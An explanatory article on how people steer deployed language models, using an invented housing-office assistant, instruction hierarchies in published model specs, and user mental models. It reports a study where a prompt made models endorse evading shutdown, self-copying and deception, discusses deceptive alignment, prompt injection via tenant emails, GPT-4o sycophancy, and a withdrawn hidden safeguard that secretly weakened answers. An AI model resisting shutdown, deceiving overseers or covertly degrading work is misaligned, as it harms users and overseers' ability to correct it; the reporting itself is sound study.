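# Steerable AI and how people direct a model's behaviour after deployment

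## What it means to steer a trained model

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves after its developer has trained and released it. Most people steer by typing. They ask for a shorter answer, complain about the tone, or write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Some rate answers, move sliders or train the model further on their own examples. Steerability is how well a person can get the model to behave in a way that serves their particular goal. The subject draws on machine learning and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers in human-computer interaction had described much of the difficulty of steering by the mid-1980s.

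In an invented example, a municipal housing office uses an assistant to draft letters to tenants about repairs, rent arrears and transfers. A software company, the operator, built the assistant on a model that another firm trained. The drafts are accurate but chatty, and they run to a page and a half. The staff want them shorter and more formal.

### Why the habit has no switch

A programmer can't change the length of the assistant's letters by editing a line of code, as they could in ordinary software, because a language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (parameters) that together turn an input text into a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the parameters. The network first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In a later stage, post-training, the developer adjusts it with example answers and ratings until it behaves like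 an assistant. The chatty tone arose somewhere in that process, perhaps because the people who rated answers liked friendly ones. Nobody wrote it as a rule, and the parameters that produce it also produce the assistant's grammar and whatever it has learned about tenancy law.

After release, people can still change a model's input text, its activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes that text) and its parameters. Researchers define "steering" differently. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) limits the word to adding text or altering activations while the model is in use. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, also count further training that builds the aims of a user or a group into the parameters. The wider definition is more practical, since a housing office that wants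 to fix its model's tone has little reason to care which method works. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, pointed out that retraining requires computing power and access to the parameters, and that changing activations requires access to the model's internals. Few users have these resources, so the office can usually change only the text.

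Written instructions have to overcome what the model learned in training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes models that are asked to play a six-year-old or a struggling student but drift back toward articulate, knowledgeable answers, because post-training made them fluent in one role. The housing office's request is milder but raises a different problem. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) observes that people often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" and rarely for text that is "more formal but shorter". If formal writing in the training data also tended to be long, the model may have learned the two together, and asking for more formal text will also make it longer. The paper calls such an unrequested change a side effect and distinguishes it from miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the direction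 the person asked for.

### The steering loop

Steering a trained model is a cycle in which a person forms a goal and expresses it, the model's behaviour changes or fails to, and the person judges the result and tries again. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) divided such a cycle into seven stages: establishing a goal, forming an intention, specifying the actions, executing them, perceiving the system's state, interpreting it, and evaluating it against the goal. He considered these stages an approximation. Users skip and repeat stages, and someone monitoring a machine may form a goal only after an alarm.

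In Norman's example, a writer prints a draft of a letter from a word processor and thinks it looks wrong. The goal "improve the appearance" becomes "use block paragraphs", which becomes "replace every .pp in the source file with .sp". After making the replacement, the writer has to format and print the file again to see whether it helped. Norman named two gaps where this process goes wrong: the gulf of execution, between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation, between what the system displays and the person's knowing whether they got what they wanted. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) treats both as problems of language. The first is whether people can say what they want in the terms the system offers, and the second is how much work it takes to tell from the output whether they got it.

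When a model accepts plain English, the gulf of execution shifts from learning commands to predicting what they will do. The letter writer of 1986 had to learn what .pp and .sp meant, but after that each command did one known thing. A housing clerk can type "more formal" on the first day but can't know what will happen. Ziems and colleagues adopt the term "gulf of envisioning", coined by other researchers in 2024, for the distance between what a user has in mind and the prompt they write, which typically lacks detail the model needs.

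Norman also complained about his refrigerator, which had one dial marked for the freezer and another for fresh food. Each dial seemed to affect both compartments, probably because they shared a cooling unit. Instructions to a model may overlap in the same way, so that asking for a "shorter" answer also changes how formal it is, and asking for a "more formal" one also changes its length.

When evaluating the result, the clerk can count words but has to judge formality by eye. She must compare the shorter draft with the old one to notice that it has lost the sentence about the deadline for appeals, and she can infer little about the next hundred letters from one good one. Hutchins and colleagues describe an operator who cares how fast the water in a tank is rising but has a gauge that shows only the level. The operator has to work out the rate by subtracting one reading from another. Delay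 makes evaluation harder. If the office learns of the missing sentence a month later, when tenants start to miss the deadline, nobody will remember which instruction removed it.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether repeated feedback would bring a model to a target if evaluation were perfect. They treat a conversation as a control system in which, at each turn, the user supplies an input, the model returns a text that depends on everything so far, and a measuring function scores the text. They asked three small models for stories at a set formality between 0 and 1. After each miss, a templated message gave the model the target score and the score its story had received. Over five turns, the stories tended to overshoot the target rather than close in on it. Given only the request, none of the three models could cover the whole range of formality,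 but two could once the prompt included five examples. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

The figures do not carry over to the housing office, because these models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants and clerks do not ask for "formality 0.3". They do show that even exact feedback can fail to make the steering loop work when the means of steering controls the behaviour only weakly. In Norman's terms, the gulf of execution stayed open even though the gulf of evaluation was closed.

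### Two definitions of steerability

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability as how well a user with a specific goal can guide a model to achieve it. Miehling and colleagues focus on the model instead, defining steerability as the extent to which someone can move it along a given dimension. Ziems and colleagues still used that definition in 2026.

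Miehling and colleagues start from the model's baseline, its behaviour with no steering. They then add one or more statements of principle to the system prompt, ask the model yes-or-no questions, and measure how far the answers have shifted. They studied traits of personality and outlook, but the same arithmetic works for the formality of letters. Suppose the drafts score 0.7 for formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can rise by 0.3 or fall by 0.7, and they call these amounts the steering capacity in each direction. An instruction that raises the score to 0.8 has an upward index of 0.1, and one that lowers it to 0.2 has a downward index of 0.5. (The real calculation compares distributions of answers, not single scores.) The six models they tested in 2024 often had lopsided baselines and moved more easily in one direction than the other. Those models are now old, but Chang and colleagues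 found in 2025 that newer and larger ones still changed things the user had not asked them to change.

This definition includes neither a user nor a goal. The steering statements came from a dataset, so a model could score well even if the housing staff never found wording that works. Without a goal, there is no way to tell whether a rise of 0.1 is exactly right or far too little. And because each statement in the dataset is labelled for only one trait, the measure does not capture that the letters grew longer as they grew more formal. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and add that yes-or-no answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in free text.

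Vafa and colleagues' definition covers all of these things together, so it measures the value the clerk lost without separating the effect of too little formality from that of too much length. The result also depends on her skill and the interface as much as on the model. The definition also treats her goal as fixed, whereas Norman noted that evaluating an outcome often produces new goals. A clerk who sees the formal letter she asked for may decide that she does not like it.

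Chang and colleagues take a middle approach. They represent the user's goal as a point in a space of text attributes, such as length and formality, and measure how far the output lands from that point. This detects the problem with the letter that became formal and long, but it works only for goals that someone can score. Their tests also used prompts from a template, so they again leave out the clerk's difficulty in finding the words.

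For the housing office, the user's version is the one that matters, and movement along a dimension is best used to diagnose why the staff are failing. Neither definition settles who is entitled to steer, since a tenant who hides an instruction in an email to the office is also a user with a goal.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

A clerk who ends up with a poor letter may have a model that cannot write a better one, or a model that can and that she could not get to do it. Vafa and colleagues separate these cases with a short piece of algebra. Let $r$ be a function that gives the value of any output to a particular user with a particular goal. Let $X$ be the set of all conceivable outputs, $S_m$ the producible set (everything that model $m$ is able to output), and $h(m,r)$ the output this user actually ends up with. Write $r^*_X$ for the highest value found anywhere in $X$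 and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the highest value found in the producible set. Then

$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r)))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the best conceivable letter is worth 10 to the clerk, the best letter the model can write is worth 9, and after several attempts she has one worth 5. Her total loss of 5 consists of a producibility gap of 10 − 9 = 1 and a steerability gap of 9 − 5 = 4. An operator who only extends what the model can write will recover at most 1. Recovering the other 4 depends on a better interface, a model that follows instructions more closely, or a clerk with more practice. The producibility gap might well be the larger one for a letter in a language that the training data barely covered, since Ziems and colleagues warn that prompting has limited range where the training data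 are thin.

A small steerability gap does not by itself make a model useful. If a model answers every request with "We have received your enquiry," its producible set has one member, so whatever the clerk types, she gets the best output the model can give. The steerability gap is therefore zero for every user and every goal. But if that sentence is worth 1 to her and the ideal reply is worth 10, the producibility gap is 9.

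Vafa and colleagues ran a milder version of this with an image generator by restricting its random seeds (the starting numbers that make one prompt yield different pictures on different runs). With fewer seeds, people steered closer to their targets, but the model became worse at matching pictures from outside its own range. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since the image model DALL-E 3 is more capable than its predecessor and no harder to steer. But designers have long known about it. Hutchins and colleagues described how a command language made for one kind of task makes that task easy and others impossible, and they quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis on the opposite extreme, in which "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". If the operator replaced the assistant's text box with three fixed templates, the staff would choose among them without error but lose every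 other letter they might need.

The word "able" is the weak point in the algebra. A language model that picks each word at random according to its probabilities has some chance, however tiny, of producing almost any text. Taken literally, the producible set therefore contains nearly everything, and the producibility gap almost vanishes. The definition needs a cut-off. When Cheng and colleagues estimate what a model can reach, they discard outcomes that turn up less often than a chosen threshold. The threshold affects how the total is split between the two gaps. If the letter worth 9 appears once in a million attempts and so does not count, and the best remaining letter is worth 7, the producibility gap grows from 1 to 3 and the other gap shrinks from 4 to 2, while the total stays at 5. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by giving people a target that the same model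 has already produced.

### How long a change lasts and whom it reaches

When a clerk types "make this shorter and more formal", she changes the letter in front of her and perhaps the rest of that conversation. If the operator puts the same words into the system prompt, every clerk gets shorter, more formal letters until someone deletes the line. Some assistants also store a user's preferences between sessions, so a change can last for that user alone. Changes to the model's activations last as long as the software keeps applying them. Further training changes the model's parameters for everyone who uses that copy, and to undo it the operator has to go back to an earlier copy or train again.

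Because users differ, it matters how many of them a change affects. Ziems and colleagues distinguish personalisation, which fits a model to an individual or a set of users, from steering toward the shared norms of a community, and they stress that members of a community disagree with one another. Suppose the arrears team wants brief, stiff letters, but a colleague who writes to elderly tenants finds that brief letters lead to confused phone calls. A new system prompt raises the value of the arrears clerk's letters from 5 to 8 and lowers the value of the colleague's from 8 to 4. The average falls from 6.5 to 6, although the person who asked for the change will report a success.

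## Deciding what may be steered, and by whom

The new system prompt helped one clerk and hurt her colleague because nobody had decided whose letters it should apply to. Designers have to decide that before they choose how to steer the assistant. They can begin by listing its behaviours. For each one, they then set a default and decide how far the behaviour may vary, who may change it, how long a change lasts and who learns of it.

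The list should include behaviours that nobody will ask to change. The sentence about the appeal deadline disappeared when a clerk asked for brevity, and a designer who lists only length and tone leaves that sentence unprotected. For the housing office, the operator and the office's managers might agree on this:

| Behaviour | Default | Permitted range | Who may change it | How long a change lasts | Who learns of it |
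|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One page | Half a page to two pages | Each clerk | Until that clerk resets it | The clerk |
| Formality | Formal | Plain to formal | Each clerk | One letter | The clerk |
| Language | English | Languages the operator has tested | Each clerk | One letter | The clerk |
| Appeal deadline | In every letter | None | Operator, if the law changes | Until the law changes again | All staff |
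| Sums owed | As in the tenant's record | None | Nobody | n/a | n/a |
| Sending a letter | Only after a clerk approves it | Automatic for repair receipts | Office manager | Three months | All staff |
| Instructions inside tenants' emails | Assistant ignores them | None | Nobody | n/a | Clerk sees a warning |
| Help with threats or fraud | Model refuses | None | The model's developer | Until the developer changes it | Operator |

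The ranges differ mainly because a bad setting harms different people in each case. A clerk who picks a clumsy tone can see it and fix it, but a tenant who never hears of the deadline loses his appeal because of a setting he had no part in choosing. Ziems and colleagues call people in his position indirect stakeholders, and give the example of patients whose doctors take notes with a language model. They have no formula for deciding whom to put first, but they suggest asking who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, and the tenant fits both descriptions.

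### How developers rank instructions

The operator cannot enforce this table alone, because the model's developer has already trained it to put some people's instructions ahead of others'. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. (OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which is the operator in the housing example.)

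The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or undermining the ranking itself. System rules also come only from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or the user's age. Operators' instructions rank third and users' fourth. Guidelines, which are mostly stylistic defaults, rank last, and anyone can override them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

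The levels also differ in how explicit a request must be. Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults at the user level, and only an explicit instruction can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring people to say when they want the model to take a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

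Suppose the operator's system prompt reads "Letters must fit on one page", and a clerk who writes to elderly tenants types "Take two pages and explain each step". The operator outranks the clerk, so a model that follows the ranking keeps to one page. But according to the table, clerks control length. The operator should have written "One page, unless the clerk asks for another length".

Quoted passages, web pages and tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority tells the model to act on them. Under this rule, an instruction that the tenant hides in an email has no authority, provided the operator's software marks the email as quoted material. If the software pastes the email unmarked into the clerk's message, the tenant's instruction has the same authority as the clerk's own words.

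OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Operators still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. However, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and added guidance on inferring what people want from memories and other context. In March it had defended written defaults by arguing that they let people predict what a model will do. A user who doesn't specify a tone may now find it harder to tell from the Spec which one she will get.

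The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks the parties less strictly. By default, Claude trusts Anthropic most, operators less, and users somewhat less than operators. Operators can narrow or widen what users may change, within Anthropic's limits, but they cannot remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with weapons of mass destruction, apply no matter who is giving Claude instructions.

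Both companies let operators restrict users a good deal. OpenAI justifies this by arguing that operators who restrict users too tightly will lose out in an open market. Competition is poor protection for the people in the housing office, because the clerk uses whatever assistant her employer bought and the tenant can hardly change landlords over a letter.

A written ranking also describes only how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. For the rows of the table with no permitted range, the operator would do better not to rely on instructions. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can check that every draft includes the appeal deadline.

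### The argument from disagreement

The main argument for letting people steer a model is that their values conflict. A developer could avoid most of this apparatus by training one good behaviour that nobody can alter, but if no single answer to a contested request suits everyone, that behaviour imposes some people's values on the rest. A steerable model can serve each person from within their own outlook. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this ability steerable pluralism, and distinguishes it from presenting the whole range of reasonable answers and from matching the spread of opinion in a population. Asked whether rent control is fair, a model could summarise the main positions, answer yes as often as the public does, or argue the tenants' union's case for a user who requests it. A model writing a letter to a tenant has fewer options, because the letter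 must have one tone and somebody has to choose it.

OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2026. It held that even a very capable model could not work out the right way to behave from an instruction to "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. OpenAI also did not want its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, since the company would then be deciding what is moral for an enormous number of people. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical defence of it.

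The argument supports letting clerks control a model's tone and letting users choose which side it argues in a political debate. It does not support letting anyone steer the figure the model gives for a tenant's arrears, because a dispute over what the tenant owes is not a conflict of values.

One objection is that a model which adopts each user's outlook will flatter them, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Requiring an explicit instruction partly answers this, because a user who asks for the best case for rent control knows that she is getting one side. She would not know this if the assistant had inferred her politics from old conversations and begun to agree with her. But the requirement does not protect someone who explicitly asks for agreement and then believes what she reads.

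Harm to third parties is a harder problem, because the function $r$ in the last section counts only the value to the user. A clerk under pressure to collect arrears might ask for a letter implying that the tenant has no right of appeal. If the model writes it well, the clerk's steerability gap is zero, so the letter counts as a success even though it could harm the tenant.

The usual reply is to limit what can be steered. The appeal deadline is fixed, and the Spec's root rules set fixed limits to prevent more serious harms. This works, but it weakens the original argument, because somebody has to set the limits and people disagree about those too. A reader who thinks that no decent assistant would help to found a tobacco company wants a different limit from OpenAI's. Steering within limits leaves a developer with fewer questions to settle for everyone, but still some, so the developer of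 a general-purpose model has good reason to keep its fixed rules few, as OpenAI says it tries to. The housing office has narrower purposes and tenants to protect, so it can reasonably fix much more.

### Steerable, aligned and corrigible

The letter that denies the right of appeal shows how a model can be steerable without being aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with the interests and values of the people it affects. A model can also be aligned but hard to steer. For example, an assistant that wrote every tenant a fair and accurate letter but ignored all requests about length would be well aligned for this job and barely steerable.

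A third property is corrigibility, which means that a model accepts correction by its developers and does not resist when they retrain it or shut it down. This is separate from following users' wishes, since a model could follow every clerk's wishes about tone and still work around an order to stop. The two can conflict if a user tells a model to keep running whatever its developer does. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

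*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, January 2026) divides steerability according to who does the steering. Authorised steerability is the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, while unauthorised steerability is the ability of attackers to get behaviour that the builders disallow. Safety requires a lot of the first, so that an order to stop works, and security requires very little of the second. Meeting both requirements is difficult because the two kinds of steerability may depend on the same mechanism.

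Hoscilowicz used 76 written scenarios that invite a model to do things such as evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive people. Theorists call such conduct instrumentally convergent because it would help with almost any goal. Hoscilowicz added one of two short texts to each prompt. The first told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its task first and to preserve its ability to act. The second required openness and compliance with human overrides. A separate model then judged the replies. A 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, post-trained to follow instructions, endorsed the unwanted conduct in 81.69% of its replies with the first text and 2.82% with the second. The rate for the version without post-training changed much less, from 60.00% to 25.35%, so post-training made the model more responsive to both texts.

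Hoscilowicz also uses these results against the view that control must weaken as capability grows. Under the restraining text, the 30-billion-parameter instruction-trained model misbehaved in 2.82% of cases, against 4.23% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The difference is about one scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into a few percentage points. The larger model also refused to engage in about a fifth of the restrained cases, which accounts for some of its low rate. Among the versions trained for longer reasoning, the rate under restraint fell from 9.86% to 4.23% with size, but the total swing between the two texts shrank slightly, from 71.83 points to 69.01. There is no sign in these results that control collapses between 4 and 30 billion parameters. However, both sizes are small by the standards of late 2026, and the broader claim that a system far more capable than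 humans could stay highly steerable remains a conjecture.

The method also cannot detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because that protects some other aim it has learned. Much of the worry about losing control concerns such models. They would obey the restraining text too, so a low score cannot distinguish them from corrigible ones, and Hoscilowicz deliberately draws no conclusions about what goes on inside the models. Evidence on that point would have to come from how models act when developers try to retrain them.

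The more immediate lesson for the housing office is that if one sentence can switch on a disposition, another may switch it off. Ranking instructions is meant to make a sentence's effect depend on who wrote it. This can work when people use the model through the developer's servers, but anyone who downloads the parameters can train the restraint away. Hoscilowicz considers withholding the parameters the only widely used way to keep a model easy for authorised people to steer and harder for others. Other proposals include deleting dangerous knowledge from a model and building it so that further training ruins it, but neither is dependable yet.

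### Steering that users are not told about

The developer is at the top of the ranking and can change a model's behaviour without asking or telling anyone. OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that users may not know of an operator's instructions and that operators may not know of OpenAI's. It promises to be open about significant changes in its own consumer products and never to use hidden messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It encourages operators to do the same but does not require it.

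Some undisclosed changes are accidents. ChatGPT lets subscribers choose how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened two of the settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The update also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February. Until then, people who had chosen "Extended" got less reasoning than before under the same label.

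On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in developing rival frontier models. The release document originally stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", as quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Other safeguards openly passed a risky request to a weaker model, but these would make Fable's own answers less effective by altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a direction in the activations that strengthens or weakens a trait) or lightly retraining the model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On 11 June it reversed course, telling WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising, as Willison also reported.

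In the corrected *System Card* (2026), Anthropic still defends the restriction itself. Its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the company fears speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards. Concealing the restriction is attractive because people who do not know it exists will not look for a way around it.

A hidden safeguard harms everyone who cannot tell whether it has affected them. Critics cited the basic expectation that a tool either does what someone asks or tells them that it won't (Fortune, 2026). A user who gets a bad answer normally suspects her prompt or the limits of the model. Here the safeguard would have been a third possible cause, which she could not check, and she might have spent days rewording a request when no wording would work. Some innocent users would have been affected, because Anthropic admits that it put coverage ahead of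 precision when it built its detectors. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that the safeguard affected few people but stresses that their work helps AI to spread and helps others to understand it. If they publish measurements of a model that someone has secretly weakened, the errors will affect people well beyond the 0.03% of traffic subject to the safeguard.

The research organisation Forethought adds in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke Anthropic's own constitution, under which Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Forethought argues that a company's promise about how it trains a model means little if the company can undo it by adding a layer afterwards. This objection applies even for someone who thinks the restriction was wise. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but also wanted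 the restriction removed.

Since the change, Anthropic's own apps hand such a request to an older model and notify the user. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, the default is to block the request and return a reason to that software. A clerk in the housing office would see the reason only if the operator had written code to show it to her.

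## Finding out what users believe about the model

A clerk who types "make this shorter" is guessing how the assistant will respond. She has no time to try every instruction, so she picks the one she expects to work best. Suppose she expects "make this shorter" to produce a letter worth 8 and "cut the second paragraph" to produce one worth 6. In fact, "make this shorter" also removes the office's phone number and produces a letter worth 5, while "cut the second paragraph" would have produced one worth 7. Her wrong prediction has added 2 to her steerability gap.

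A person's mental model of a system consists of her beliefs about how it works and how it will respond. Some of the clerk's beliefs are about what the assistant can do. If she wrongly thinks it writes poor Polish, she will never ask it for a Polish letter. Others are about how it will interpret an instruction, such as whether "formal" will also make the letter longer, or how long a correction will last. After telling the assistant to stop using tenants' first names, she may expect it to remember the next day. She can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. Most experiments have tested only beliefs about what a system can do.

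### Teaching people how a system works

An early experiment tested how people expect a music recommender to take their instructions. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or set the station to prefer or avoid certain words. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it used the words people applied to artists to decide which artists were similar. Knowing this can help users choose better words, because a rare one such as "Merseybeat" steers the station better than a common one such as "oldies".

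The test of understanding had six questions, each asking which of four actions would best achieve a given goal. A right answer counted +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals ran from −24 to +24. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first day and the fifth. The other group's scores did not improve significantly with use, but its members' average confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, level with the longer-tutorial group.

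Whether the lesson helped anyone steer is less clear. Satisfaction with the music did not differ significantly between the groups, and a person's final score did not predict it either. People whose scores rose most between the first day and the fifth said more often that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Nobody was assigned to improve, so people could also have learned more because they adjusted the station more. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this because adjusting went with learning only in the group with the longer tutorial. That is suggestive, but not conclusive with about thirty people in each group.

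The firmer result is that 15 minutes of explanation gave people lasting knowledge, while five days of use did not. The operator of the housing assistant would struggle to give a similar explanation, because nobody can state the rule by which making a language model's answers more formal also makes them longer, so users have to learn by watching what the assistant does.

### Learning when a system fails

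Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied that kind of learning with a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting pays on average only when

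$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8.$$

If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts its every recommendation earns nothing on average. To make money, she has to learn which objects it gets wrong.

On average, workers did learn which objects Marvin got wrong. One worker played a game in which Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and took about half the game to see that colour was irrelevant. Workers did better when one simple rule described the errors than when two rules did, and worse when each object had more features to consider.

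Workers found inconsistent errors much harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of workers choosing correctly rose towards 100%. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so these shares may be higher than they would be for all workers. A language model that picks its words partly at random probably resembles the harder case, since it can fail at a request it handled yesterday.

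A newer experiment, reported in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. In it, 45 people read machine translations of French recordings and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then tried to answer a question from the finished text. Each sentence readers sent reduced a reward of 12 points, and they lost 6 points if they missed the sentence that misled the program.

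Over 16 passages, people with fluent or intermediate French became better at finding the bad sentences. People with basic French did not, and began sending more sentences to be safe. Readers relied mostly on visible flaws such as an incomplete sentence, and someone who can't follow the original has few other clues. The groups were small, with 13 to 18 people each, but the result applies to the housing office, where a clerk who reads no Polish could send a hundred Polish letters and never learn when the assistant gets them wrong.

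Han and colleagues also tried two aids. A transcript of the speech the system had recognised helped people learn where it failed. Highlighting the likely errors raised people's accuracy, but they came to depend on the highlights and learned less about the system.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Making an assistant more accurate can hurt users who have learned where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a version of the Marvin game in which Marvin received an update partway through. Workers' earnings rose when the update made Marvin more accurate without adding errors on objects where they had learned to trust it, but fell when the update improved accuracy and moved the errors to new places.

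Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the old Marvin is right on 80 objects out of 100, and a worker knows exactly which. She accepts its verdict on those and uses the button for the rest, so she earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new Marvin is right on 90 objects, but it is wrong on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. If she carries on as before, she earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, half her earlier total, even though Marvin now makes half as many mistakes.

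The remedy in that work is to penalise a new version during training for errors on cases that the old one handled correctly, and to accept some loss of accuracy. An operator that doesn't train the model can still keep a file of requests that staff already trust it to handle, and run them on each new version before switching. In the game, performance recovered because workers found out at once when they had wrongly accepted a verdict, whereas the housing office might not find out until a tenant complains.

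### Generalising from a few answers

People can ask a language model for almost anything, so they have to extrapolate from the few requests they have tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

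Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers used an algorithm to look for pairs that would. The changes were regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to predict many of them. BERT's predictions gave an average chance of 46% that someone would change their mind after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), two earlier studies also found that people judge a system more harshly for failing an easy task than a hard one.

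These ways of judging a person can mislead when applied to a model. They are sensible for people, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus. But the open model Llama-2 70B worked out who was playing where after a series of swaps in a football team, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

A more capable model can serve people worse if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People quickly see the weaker model's limits and use it only for arithmetic. They conclude that the stronger one is good at mathematics, give it all three kinds of problem, and get wrong answers to every question on single-variable calculus.

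Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the time. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, giving more weight to misplaced confidence when mistakes were more serious. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. It had the worst score, 0.379, for users who demand 99% confidence, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. That difference is slight, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. The result is good evidence that greater ability alone does not make a model more predictable, but weaker evidence that it makes a model less predictable.

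All eight models are now old, but later work suggests the same. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models did well on one test of a concept but badly on another that would be easy for a person who understood the concept. For example, a model might correctly define a metaphor but fail to recognise one. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, and reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

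Experience alone may not correct such beliefs. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an economic consequence: a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable. Repeating the before-and-after survey with a current model would test this more directly.

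### Folk theories of feeds and chatbots

When people can't see how a system works, they make up explanations, which researchers call folk theories. In 2015, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. They thought they had missed a friend's post by scrolling too fast, or that the friend had excluded them. Of the 15 who knew, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared much more often than others.

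People with a false theory of how a system works act on the wrong thing. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who put product names in their posts because they thought the algorithm favoured commercial words. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, though the feed was showing those pictures because they were popular. The researchers showed their own participants which posts the feed had hidden. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as before, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it.

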